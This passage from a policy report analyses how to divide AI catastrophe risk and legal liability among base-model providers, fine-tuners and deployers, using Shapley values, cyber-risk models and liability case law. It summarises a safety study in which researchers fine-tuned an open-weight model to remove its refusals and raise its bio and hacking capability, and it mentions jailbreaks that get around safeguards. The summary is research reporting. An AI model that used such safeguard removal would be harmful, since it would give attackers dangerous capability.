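The last-in rule counts the loss four times when one switch is enough to prevent it, as in a supply chain where any company could have prevented the harm. If all four agents must switch, as with four rival developers who could each cause the catastrophe alone, the rule assigns no blame. The Banzhaf index assigns too much blame in total when two or three agents must switch, and too little when one or all four must. Average participation never assigns more than the loss, but it assigns little blame when the agents had to act together.

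Only the Shapley value always divides the whole loss among the agents, but it failed a different test in a second simulation. One agent steered through a grid with dangerous squares, and another could override it but incurred a penalty for doing so. The second agent chose its strategy using a model of the first and performed best when that model was accurate, so it should have received the least blame in that case. The second agent did receive the least blame then under the last-in rule and average participation, but not under the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index.

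Better performance can attract more blame. Suppose a fine-tuner and a deployer are both careless and create a risk of 10 points. The deployer could lower this to 8 by doing its best, a careful fine-tuner could lower it to 2, and together they could lower it to zero. The deployer's Shapley share is 2 points, the average of the reduction it could make now (10 − 8 = 2) and the reduction it could make if the fine-tuner were careful (2 − 0 = 2).

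The deployer then installs a filter designed for careless fine-tuning, and the risk falls to 9. But the filter works badly with careful fine-tuning, where the risk would now be 4 instead of 2. The deployer's share becomes the average of 1 and 4, or 2.5 points. Its share has risen even though the actual risk has fallen, because half the weight in the average goes to a hypothetical case in which the fine-tuner is careful.

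Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no rule can divide the whole loss, treat equal actors equally, assign nothing to actors who make no difference, and ensure that an actor's share never rises when its behaviour improves. A regulator has to give up one of the four. If the shares must add up to a fixed total, as they must for a limit on risk, some actor's share may rise after it improves its behaviour. If rewarding improvement matters more, the last-in contribution does so reliably, but its shares do not add up to the total.

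They also tested what happens when the person assigning blame does not know exactly how each agent behaves. Relying on a best guess typically led to too much blame for an agent, and the error grew with the uncertainty. They built cautious versions of the rules, which never assign an agent more blame than it would receive if the facts were known. The cautious last-in rule and max-efficient rationality soon assigned no blame. Average participation stayed closest to its correct values, while the Shapley value distributed more blame but was further from its correct values. These simulations had only two or four agents, and the researchers knew the environment perfectly, which nobody does for an AI catastrophe.

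### Countries' shares of global warming

In climate policy, the choice of method has mattered much less. In the negotiations that led to the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, Brazil proposed that countries cut emissions in proportion to their responsibility for the greenhouse effect. This requires dividing past warming among countries, and warming does not rise in exact proportion to emissions.

*Comparison of formalisms for attributing responsibility for climate change* (Trudinger and Enting, 2005) compared seven attribution methods. The results typically differed by up to a few percent, with the largest differences for regions whose emissions had followed an unusual path over time.

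One of the two methods they considered most suitable is closely related to Euler allocation. Enting explains in *Attribution of Responsibility for Climate Change* that this method multiplies a country's emissions in each year by the sensitivity of warming to emissions in that year, then adds up the years. The sensitivity is the same for every country because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from. Countries can therefore receive different shares per tonne only if they emitted at different times, which helps explain why the methods produce similar shares.

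Other choices affected the results much more than the attribution method did. Trudinger and Enting estimated that the range of results from different attribution methods was about a fifth of the range from different climate models, gases, feedbacks and other assumptions. *Analysing countries' contribution to climate change* (den Elzen, Fuglestvedt and colleagues, 2005) found that counting only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, instead of all Kyoto Protocol gases and land-use emissions, raised the share of the OECD's mostly rich members by 21 percentage points and lowered Asia's by 14. World Weather Attribution's *Assigning historical responsibilities for extreme weather events* acknowledges that countries' shares also depend on value judgments.

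The definition of the risk may also matter more than the method for AI, but the differences between methods are unlikely to be as small as they are for carbon dioxide emissions, because a base model and a deployer's customer list are not interchangeable in the way that two tonnes of carbon dioxide are. In Example 2, the methods that allocate all of the risk disagree by a factor of three about B's share, even though they use the same coalition risks.

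Climate attribution also becomes harder when the harm has a threshold. In *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025) studied 213 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023 and the emissions of 180 fossil-fuel and cement producers. They found that each producer's emissions alone were enough to make possible 16 to 53 heatwaves that would have been virtually impossible in a preindustrial climate. Even at 16 each, the counts would total 2,880, more than thirteen times the number of heatwaves studied, because the same heatwave appears in many producers' counts. The counts can show that a producer's emissions were large enough to matter, but a court could not use them as percentages of the damage.

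## Estimating the numbers for AI systems

No published study appears to give shares of catastrophic risk for named AI developers, or a complete coalition table for a real supply chain. An evaluator could still gather some evidence about every entry in a table like the one in Example 2.

| Coalition | Evidence an evaluator could gather | What would remain a guess |
|---|---|---|
| B | Tests of the base model with its original safeguards | How many people would misuse it |
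| B and F | The same tests after fine-tuning | How many people could obtain this version |
| B and D | Tests of the ordinary model with the deployer's tools, and records of misuse | How much misuse the records miss |
| F and D without B | The same tests on a rival's base model after the same fine-tuning | Whether F and D would have switched to it |
| B, F and D | Tests of the finished product, and incident reports | The chance of a catastrophe that has never happened |

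The tests measure what a system can do, but not how likely anyone is to cause a catastrophe with it. To work out that likelihood, an analyst also has to estimate how many attackers there are, how often they succeed and how much damage they do.

### What fine-tuning adds to a base model

OpenAI has tested part of the chain. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned the model as a malicious actor might (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed a skilled attacker who had a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train such a model from scratch. This attacker is in F's position in Example 2.

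Researchers trained a released model to stop refusing unsafe requests, and its refusals fell to almost zero with little loss of general ability. They also trained it to do as well as possible in biology and in hacking challenges. Its scores on many biology tests rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had become more capable. On one set of written questions, the released model scored zero because it would not answer, and the fine-tuned version outscored human experts. The fine-tuned version still scored below experts at troubleshooting laboratory protocols.

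OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed this work. The group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

On the written questions, the base model and fine-tuning look like perfect complements. Neither scores anything alone, so the Shapley value would give each half of the final score. But the base model's score of zero is probably too low. When other models refused to answer, Wallace and colleagues used jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safeguards. A user could try the same on gpt-oss without fine-tuning. Any success would raise the base model's stand-alone score and therefore its share.

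The study also provides evidence of what a fine-tuner could do without OpenAI's model. On most of the biology tests, some other downloadable model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. This suggests that releasing gpt-oss added little, because an attacker could have started from a rival's model. But Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, and they acknowledge that this understates what those models could do at worst. The comparison therefore overstates the difference gpt-oss makes. Likewise, in Example 2, B's Shapley share is too high if the entry for F and D without B is too low.

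OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology-related material in the training data for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini, which had similar general abilities. After OpenAI trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general abilities would predict. The precaution may matter for blame because it shows that the base provider took some care, but it did not noticeably reduce the capability that a fine-tuner could exploit.

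### From test scores to expected harm

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to turn test scores into estimates of harm. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they calculated an expected annual loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

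As in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the researchers first estimated each factor for attackers without significant help from AI. They then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve particular tasks from two sets of hacking tests. They considered two capability levels, one matching the best systems of late 2025 and the other high enough to solve every task in both sets. Anterola and colleagues reported in July 2026 that models could solve about 93% of one set, so the second level is no longer remote for that set.

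Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each made 50 estimates with ranges, discussed them with the others and then revised them. Because this process takes weeks or months, Murray and colleagues used a language model for the other eight scenarios and prompted it to answer as five different experts. A human expert checked the model's answers for implausible values.

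The best AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. Murray and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the change in estimated loss in each scenario among the four factors. No factor dominated across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. They also divided the change in the chance of success among the steps of an attack. Gaining initial access to the victim's network was one of the most important steps in many scenarios but had a negative share in others.

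Some of the negative shares may come from the estimation method. In two scenarios, the estimated loss was lower with AI than without it. The simulated experts said this was because current tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which allowed for rare, very large values. Narrowing such a range lowers its average even if AI changes nothing.

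Comparing the human and simulated experts gives some idea of the uncertainty. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When all the factors were combined, the increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times larger with the human estimates than with the simulated ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

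These shares belong to factors. To assign them to companies, an analyst would have to know which company changed each factor, and a base model can change all four. Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's capabilities. They say a future version could multiply the risk by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, but they left this out because attackers could still jailbreak even the most advanced models. Safeguards are a large part of what a deployer controls, so the study offers little help in estimating a deployer's share.

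### Why the shares are in logarithms

The four factors multiply, so Murray and colleagues divided up the logarithm of the risk instead of the risk itself. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each factor contributes the same amount regardless of the order in which the factors are introduced.

Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers and makes each success eight times as damaging. If the original risk is 1, the new risk is 16, an increase of 15.

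| Factor | Multiplies risk by | Adds if it changes first | Adds if it changes second | Shapley share of the increase | Share in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 2 | 1 | 8 | 4.5 (30%) | 25% |
| Damage per success | 8 | 7 | 14 | 10.5 (70%) | 75% |

In logarithms to base 2, the factors contribute 1 and 3 out of a total of 4, which gives the 25% and 75%. These are also their shares of the actual increase if both factors grow over the same period, each at a constant percentage rate. If each instead grows by a constant amount per unit of time, the Aumann–Shapley rule gives 30% and 70%. Choosing between these splits therefore requires another assumption about the path of growth, as does choosing an activity measure for a base model.

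The logarithmic version is convenient for comparing factors, but it can't be used to divide a total when a baseline is zero, because zero has no logarithm. Baselines are zero in Example 2, where F and D create no risk without B. The baseline would also be zero for an entirely new kind of AI catastrophe, which would have had no chance of happening before AI.

The other drawback is that Murray and colleagues convert the results into percentages by dividing each contribution by the sum of the absolute values of all the contributions. If AI doubles the number of attackers but halves the damage per successful attack, the risk does not change, yet this method assigns +50% to the number of attackers and −50% to the damage. A regulator could wrongly take the +50% to mean that the additional attackers caused half of an increase in risk.

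### How access to the model changes the risk

Anterola and colleagues do include access. They separate the harm cybercrime would cause without AI from the harm AI adds, then multiply the added harm by a number for how widely the model is available. Their main calculation is for a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026.

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm, $ billion per year |
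|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | 2 | 135.8 |
| The public, through the company's servers | 1 | 67.9 |
| The public, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | 39.3 |
| Approved customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | 0.32 |
| The developer's own staff | About 0 | Less than 0.01 |

Where the table gives a range, the multiplier depends on the attacker's skill. Approval checks stop most amateurs, for example, but a state agency could pose as a legitimate customer.

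Anterola and colleagues chose the multipliers themselves and call them "uncited author priors". They also chose the figures for how much AI increases the number of attacks and, for most kinds of attack, how often the added attacks succeed. For the baseline, they used an outside estimate of $500 billion a year in global cybercrime losses, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then chose figures for ten kinds of attack that add up to this estimate, so the individual figures are not independent evidence.

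The estimate includes only one direct measure of the model's capabilities. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues use this 60% success rate for two of the ten kinds of attack, which together account for $18 billion of the $67.9 billion. Most of the rest comes from common crimes such as phishing. In their calculation, a model that failed every attempt would still add $49.9 billion.

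The calculation also assumes that AI does nothing for defence. If defensive AI prevented three quarters of the added harm from the less sophisticated attacks, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

These numbers give illustrative shares for a base-model provider and a separate deployer. A provider that keeps its model internal adds almost no harm, and a deployer without a model adds none. Public access requires both companies and adds $67.9 billion in harm, so the Shapley value assigns each about $33.95 billion. If the deployer installs the safety filters, the total falls to $39.3 billion and each share falls by $14.3 billion, which means the provider gets half the credit for the deployer's filters.

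More reliable multipliers would require data on how often false identities pass the approval checks, how often jailbreaks work, how often criminals take over approved accounts, and how secure the model is against theft. Anterola and colleagues say some of this information may not be public.

They did not produce a comparable estimate for biological weapons because they judged the evidence too thin. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, and there is no agreed way to measure how much AI helps with some of the later, physical stages. This is a serious gap for catastrophic risk because an engineered pandemic could kill far more people than ordinary cybercrime.

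### Rerunning a simulated disaster

An analyst can remove any actor from a simulation and rerun the simulation without it. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to trace extreme events to single actions by AI agents. The simulated agents worked and consumed in an economy, traded in a market, or reacted to posts on a social network. The extreme events were unusual instability in inflation or market returns, and sharp polarisation of opinion on the network.

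One study treated every action by every agent as a separate player in a Shapley calculation. To remove an action, the study replaced it with one that experts had marked as safe and let the simulated world develop from there, keeping the remaining actions exactly as recorded. A typical run had between 270 and 410 actions, too many to test every combination, so the study sampled 1,000 orderings of the actions. In versions with only 20 actions, where exact values could be calculated, the sampled results typically matched them closely.

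Removing the highest-scoring actions and rerunning the simulation tested whether the scores identified the actions that mattered. In the market with agents based on GPT-4o mini, removing the top three actions reduced the risk by 38%, and removing the top ten reduced it by 60%. Removing randomly chosen actions reduced it by about 1%. Removing the actions with the highest Shapley scores produced the largest reduction in 24 of 30 combinations of simulation, language model and number of actions removed.

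The method sometimes failed badly even when it outperformed the other methods. In the economy with agents based on Qwen-Plus, removing the three highest-scoring actions increased the risk by 32%. The Shapley value averages an action's effect over many combinations of actions, so high scores do not guarantee that removing a particular group of actions will lower the risk.

In most of the experiments, a few agents and a few types of behaviour accounted for much of the risk. In the economy, most of the risk had usually built up long before the extreme event, while in the market and the social network it appeared shortly before. Each result came from only five runs in which an extreme event occurred.

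The method holds the other agents' actions fixed when one agent acts more safely. It would therefore not account for an attacker who switches to another model when one company improves its safeguards.

A company's share of the risk can depend on whether its actions are counted separately or together. Suppose a catastrophe requires two actions by one company and one action by another. The first company receives two thirds of the risk if each action is a player, but half if each company is. When actions are the players, a company could lower its share by recording two actions as one.

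### Finding out who caused a failure

Investigators can't rerun a real incident, so they have to rely on records. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* proposes that companies document in advance which party supplied each component and how the components depend on one another, then keep detailed logs while the system runs. Investigators would use these records to estimate how likely the harm was with and without each party's decisions, which is the last-in contribution applied to a single event.

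Under the proposal, a party's responsibility is proportional to that contribution if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Institutions that could have closed the gap, such as standards bodies, bear any remaining responsibility, so the shares add up to one.

If all three companies in Example 2 could foresee the harm and institutions receive no share, B receives 46%, F 31% and D 23%, the same proportions as the rescaled last-in contributions. Like those contributions, the method handles substitutes badly. If either of two models would have been enough, it assigns all the responsibility to institutions. In other cases, the proposal's rules do not determine how large the institutional share should be.

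The paper's preliminary experiments tested an easier task. Monitors read AI agents' records while the agents worked and predicted, well above chance, which runs would fail. In one example, a monitor flagged a badly chosen search query, which the paper attributes to the developer of the agent's search skill, and a switch to an outside search engine, which it attributes to the platform operator. These attributions are the paper's interpretation, and the monitor did not test whether either company could have prevented the failure.

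In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI can find the cause of a failure. They built a dataset, Who&When, of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together. Three experts labelled the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The best automated method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step was right only 14.2% of the time. Labelling was also hard for the experts, who each spent between 23 and 31 hours on it and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

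Newer models do considerably better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on the same task in October. The table shows three models' results on the two parts of the dataset, which contain short records from automatically designed systems and longer records from a single human-designed system.

| Model | Right agent, short records | Right step, short records | Right agent, long records | Right step, long records |
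|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

In 2025, the best method found the right step in less than 9% of the long records. The new percentages for these records are all multiples of 1/28, which implies a test on only 28 cases, so small differences between the models mean little. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise found that every method it compared was much better at naming the agent than at naming the step. A near miss can still help an investigator. In *DeFA* (2026), a method that reads the record one step at a time found the exact step in about a quarter of cases, but came within three steps in about 60%.

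A model's internal activity may also contain more information than its answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of smaller models. For one seven-billion-parameter model, the classifier found the faulty step in 48% of the short records, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time.

A larger dataset, Who&When Pro, avoids some of the uncertainty about the right answer. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's makers produced 12,326 failures by inserting errors into successful runs and keeping only the runs that then failed. But the inserted errors can leave traces that make the task too easy. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of the dataset, choosing the last step that contained any reasoning identified the error 99.7% of the time, so a high score there does not show that a model understands what went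 wrong.

Even a perfect score would not show how to divide a risk among companies, because Zhang and colleagues label only the earliest error when several were each decisive. If B, F and D each made a mistake in that order, and correcting any one would have prevented the harm, B would receive all the blame. D would receive it instead under the rule that assigns each part of a risk to the last company to arrive.

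Identifying the faulty agent may not show which company is at fault either. All the agents in the automatically designed systems used the same base model, GPT-4o. An agent's wrong answer could come from the model, the agent's instructions or its tools, and in a supply chain a different company might supply each. *CENTRY* acknowledges that behaviour alone may not reveal the separate effects of a system's data, hardware and models. Investigators would need to replace one component at a time and repeat the task, which requires access to every company's part of the system. Unless the law or a contract requires it, a company has little reason to give that access to people who may blame it.

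### How estimation errors change the shares

An error that multiplies every entry by the same factor does not change anyone's percentage. If every figure in Example 2 were ten times too high, B would still have 53% of the risk under the Shapley value. The confidence interval for global cybercrime losses covers a tenfold range, but Anterola and colleagues' results all rise or fall in proportion to that one figure. Shares calculated from those results would therefore be more certain than the dollar amounts.

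An error in a single entry is different. The entry for all three companies together in Example 2 is the hardest to check, because it is the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. In the table, this entry varies from 0.6% to 6% a year while the others stay the same.

| Total risk, % per year | B's Shapley share | F's Shapley share | D's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.43 (72%) | 0.13 (22%) | 0.03 (6%) |
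| 1.2 (original estimate) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.33 (28%) | 0.23 (19%) |
| 6.0 | 2.23 (37%) | 1.93 (32%) | 1.83 (31%) |

B's share grows about fivefold, from 0.43 to 2.23 points, and D's grows 55-fold, but B's percentage of the total falls by almost half. Any increase in this entry is extra risk that requires all three companies, so the Shapley value divides it equally among them, and the percentages move towards a third each.

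Under the fixed order B, F, D, any error in the estimated total changes only the deployer's share. B's share stays at 0.2 points and F's at 0.4, while D's ranges from zero to 5.4. The deployer would therefore have good reason to dispute the estimate, and the other two companies would have none.

The entry for B alone matters much less. Varying it over a tenfold range too, from 0.04% to 0.4%, only moves B's Shapley share from 0.58 to 0.70 percentage points. Evaluators can test a base model alone more easily than they can estimate the risk from the whole chain. But in this example, even a perfect estimate of the base model's stand-alone risk would leave most of the uncertainty about the companies' shares.

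## Using shares to set charges and legal liability

A regulator could use estimated shares to charge companies every year for the risk they create, and a court could use them to divide the damages after a disaster. Either way, the rule for dividing the charges or damages also determines how much a company saves by being more careful.

### What a company saves by taking care

Suppose the catastrophe in Example 2 would cause $100 billion of damage. Each percentage point of annual risk then represents $1 billion a year in expected harm, and the chain's total risk of 1.2% represents $1.2 billion. The deployer D could spend $150 million a year on a filter that halves every part of the risk that requires D. Those parts add up to 0.6 points, so the filter would prevent $300 million of expected harm a year, twice what it costs. Whether D buys the filter depends on how much that would reduce D's charge.

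| Rule for D's annual charge | Charge without the filter | Charge with the filter | Saving | Does D buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-in marginal contribution | $600 million | $300 million | $300 million | Yes |
| Fixed order B, F, D | $600 million | $300 million | $300 million | Yes |
| B first, F and D in either order | $400 million | $200 million | $200 million | Yes |
| Last-in contribution, rescaled | $277 million | $150 million | $127 million | No |
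| Shapley value | $233 million | $117 million | $117 million | No |
| Equal thirds | $400 million | $300 million | $100 million | No |

A company has the right incentive to take care when it pays for all the harm its carelessness adds. Charging D its last-in contribution achieves this because D's care affects the total harm but not the harm that would remain without D. Each dollar of harm D prevents therefore lowers its bill by a dollar. The same is true for B and F.

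However, the three charges add up to $2.6 billion, more than twice the expected harm. Charging that much could shut down a chain worth keeping. If the three companies together earned $2 billion a year from it, the benefits would exceed the expected harm by $800 million, but the companies would lose $600 million after paying the charges.

The fixed order avoids this, because its charges add up to exactly $1.2 billion, but it gives the right incentive only to D. If F halved its part of the risk, D would receive half the benefit.

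With substitutes, last-in charges are too low to cover the harm, so a whole industry may continue when it should stop. Suppose each developer's project in Example 1 is worth as much to society as avoiding 10 points of risk. A developer that pays for its 2.88 points will continue, which is the right decision if its rivals are continuing too. But together the three projects create 89.28 points of risk for benefits worth only 30, so all three should stop, and the charges don't give any of them a reason to.

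A Shapley charge of 29.76 points would make the developers stop. When developers are identical, this charge exceeds each one's benefit exactly when the industry's total risk exceeds its total benefit. The Shapley value can therefore work better than the last-in contribution for deciding whether such an industry should exist, even though it overstates how much the risk would fall if one developer left.

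### Holmström's theorem

In 1982, the economist Bengt Holmström proved that if a rule always divides a team's output exactly among its members, they will not all choose the effort that would be best for the team. Each member bears the full burden of working harder but has to share the extra output. The theorem applies to teams whose members each choose how hard to work, while outsiders can observe only what the team produces together.

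The reasoning is the same for harm. Suppose company i pays s_i(H) when the total harm is H. It has the right incentive only if it pays an extra dollar for each extra dollar of harm, so the slope of s_i must be 1. But if the payments always add up to H, their slopes must add up to 1, while the slopes for three companies with the right incentives would add up to 3.

The theorem assumes that effort can vary by small amounts. If companies can only choose among a few fixed precautions, an exact division sometimes works.

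Holmström's solution is to bring in an outsider and no longer require the payments to equal the total harm. After a $100 billion disaster that needed all three companies, B, F and D would each pay $100 billion. The victims would receive $100 billion, and the treasury would keep the other $200 billion. Two objections are that the treasury would profit from disasters and that hardly any company could pay.

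Fixed refunds reduce the overcharging but do not remove the conflict. A regulator could charge each company its last-in contribution and refund a total of $1.4 billion, divided so that each company's starting bill equals its Shapley share. D would start with a bill of $233 million and still save the full $300 million by installing the filter. But the filter also reduces the risk that B and F pay for, so the three last-in contributions fall from a total of $2.6 billion to $1.8 billion. After the refunds, the regulator collects $400 million, while the expected harm is $900 million.

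The theorem does not strictly cover the Shapley value, which depends on the whole table of coalition risks and not just on the total harm, but it has the same weakness in a chain. If a harm requires k companies, a company that prevents a dollar of it saves only 1/k dollars. If B, F and D each halved the parts of the risk that require them, they would save 53, 42 and 39 cents respectively per dollar of harm prevented. In a chain of ten necessary companies, each would save ten cents per dollar.

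A regulator that can inspect the companies' precautions could bill D an extra $300 million for operating without the filter and divide the remaining $900 million in fixed proportions. The charges would add up to the expected harm, and D would buy the filter. Negligence law works similarly, because a company that took reasonable care owes nothing. But the regulator or court has to know which precautions are worth their cost, whereas a charge for the harm itself leaves that judgment to the company.

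### How courts divide a joint harm

Under joint and several liability, a defendant who has paid the victim's full damages can bring *contribution claims* against the others. For the victim, this liability resembles charging each company in a supply chain its last-in contribution, meaning all the harm that would not have happened without it, except that the victim collects only once. Joint liability can also cover companies that would each have caused the harm alone, though courts may need something like the NESS test to treat each as a cause. Once the contribution claims have divided the payment, the companies' shares add up to the damages, so Holmström's problem returns.

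Under *proportionate liability*, each defendant owes the victims only its own percentage of the damages. This resembles the Shapley value and other rules with full allocation, although courts often set the percentages by fault. Victims can recover less than under joint and several liability when a defendant cannot pay. Suppose B, F and D each owe a third of $90 billion, and D has only $3 billion. Under proportionate liability, the victims receive $63 billion. Under joint and several liability, B and F must also cover D's missing $27 billion, so the victims receive all $90 billion if B and F can afford it.

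Britain has tried both proportional liability and joint and several liability for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. In Barker v Corus (2006), the House of Lords decided that an employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. Many former employers no longer existed, so victims stood to lose much of their compensation. Within months, Parliament restored joint and several liability for the disease.

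*Market-share liability* comes from Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories, a 1980 decision of the Supreme Court of California. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage that later caused cancer in some of the patients' daughters. Many companies had made it, and Sindell could not show whose pills her mother had taken. The court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each would owe a percentage of the damages equal to its market share, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took.

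New York's highest court went further in Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly (1989). A company could not escape liability even with such proof, because the court based liability on the risk the company had created for the public as a whole. This is a share of risk in the sense used above, applied after the harm has happened.

If all the pills are equally dangerous and each injury comes from a single company's pills, the risks add up, so the main methods all give each company a share of the risk equal to its market share. But AI models are not equally dangerous. Suppose two developers each answer half of all queries, but one developer's model is ten times as likely as the other's to help an attacker. Market-share liability would assign half of the damages to the developer of the safer model, although that model creates only an eleventh of the risk.

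Under the US Superfund law of 1980, the owners and operators of a polluted site must pay for its clean-up whether or not they were careless, as must companies that sent waste there and some of those that transported it. Courts generally hold them jointly and severally liable unless a defendant can show a reasonable basis for dividing the harm.

Burlington Northern v. United States (2009) shows how rough such a basis can be. Two railways had owned part of a site where a chemical distributor operated. The trial judge multiplied the railways' 19% of the land by the 45% of the operating period in which the distributor used that land, and by the two thirds of the contamination that came from chemicals spilled there. The result was about 6%. The judge raised this by half to allow for possible errors, and the US Supreme Court upheld the resulting 9% share.

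This calculation divides the harm in proportion to each actor's activity, as Euler allocation does when risk is proportional to activity. It suits pollution that accumulates with each barrel, but it would not suit Example 2, where F and D create no risk without B, however active they are.

When companies sue one another under Superfund, judges can divide the cleanup costs using any factors they consider fair. These often include how much waste each company sent, how toxic it was, how careful the company had been and whether it cooperated with the government. Each company's share therefore depends on both how much it contributed to the harm and how much it was to blame.

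### Causation first, then fault

Pierre Dehez and Samuel Ferey, in work published in 2013 and 2016, used game theory to connect such legal divisions to the Shapley value. They consider a series of wrongful acts in which each act adds to the damage and would not have done so without the earlier ones. Everyone who acted up to that point shares responsibility for the addition. If D in Example 2 would not have launched without F's specialised version, the Shapley value divides the risk like this:

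| Part of the risk | Size, in points | B | F | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created by B alone | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Added by F | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |
| Added by D | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The permission rule gave the same shares when D needed permission from both other companies, and the fixed order reversed them. A court would prefer the shares in the table if it regards the base provider as the source of everything that followed, and the fixed order if it regards each later company's decision as a new cause.

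Courts can account for fault by weighting the companies unequally. If F knowingly removed the safeguards, a court might give it three times the weight of B or D, which would raise F's share to 0.66 points and lower B's to 0.42 and D's to 0.12.

The recommended procedure in American tort law is similar. The court first separates the harm by cause as far as the evidence allows, then divides the rest according to responsibility. This limits how much blame can change the result. D could not owe more than the 0.6 points it helped to add, however badly it behaved. B would be liable for the 0.2 points it created alone even if it had been careful, unless the law also required fault.

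### European rules for several companies

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*) treats software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely.

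Under the directive, if several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can hold them jointly and severally liable. The company that pays can seek contributions from the others, but national law determines how much it recovers. A company cannot reduce what it owes the victim by showing that an outsider, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage.

In Example 2, if D builds B's model into its application and a flaw in the model makes the application defective, both companies are liable. B can avoid liability by proving that the design of D's product, or D's instructions, caused the defect.

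A fine-tuner also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market. F could therefore be liable for the dangers it introduces, but not for defects in parts of the product that its changes did not affect. B can normally defend itself by proving that the defect arose after it released the model. But it loses this defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control, which includes one it authorised or consented to. Courts may have to decide whether a licence that lets any customer fine-tune a model counts as consent.

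A company that builds a small firm's software component into its product can agree by contract never to recover damages from that firm. A large deployer could then have to pay a small fine-tuner's share of the damages as well as its own.

The directive covers death, injury and some damage to individuals' property and data. It does not compensate a government for the cost of fighting a pandemic, or a business for damage to equipment used only for work. It also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. Much of the damage from a catastrophe would therefore fall under other laws.

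The EU's AI Act imposes safety and documentation duties instead of dividing damages. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company fine-tuning a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the company has to document only its own changes and new training data. The guidelines that set this threshold are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

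*EU AI Act unpacked 27*, by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the underlying question is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the company does not know and cannot estimate how much computing power the original model took, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 calculations for models that pose systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others.

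Computing power is a poor guide to how much risk a fine-tuner adds. Wallace and colleagues removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals in a study of attackers who could not afford to train such a model from scratch. In Example 2, F could contribute its 0.8 points using a tiny fraction of the computing power that B used. F would then have none of a model provider's duties, although it might still have duties as the provider or deployer of an AI system.

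Gardhouse and colleagues describe the Act's wider difficulty as a "many hands problem". Requiring providers to disclose information does not adequately address responsibility scattered across several companies. EU lawmakers have also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have allowed courts to request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, to presume causation (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*). In February 2025, the Commission announced that it expected to drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October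 2025. That December, the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee decided against challenging the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

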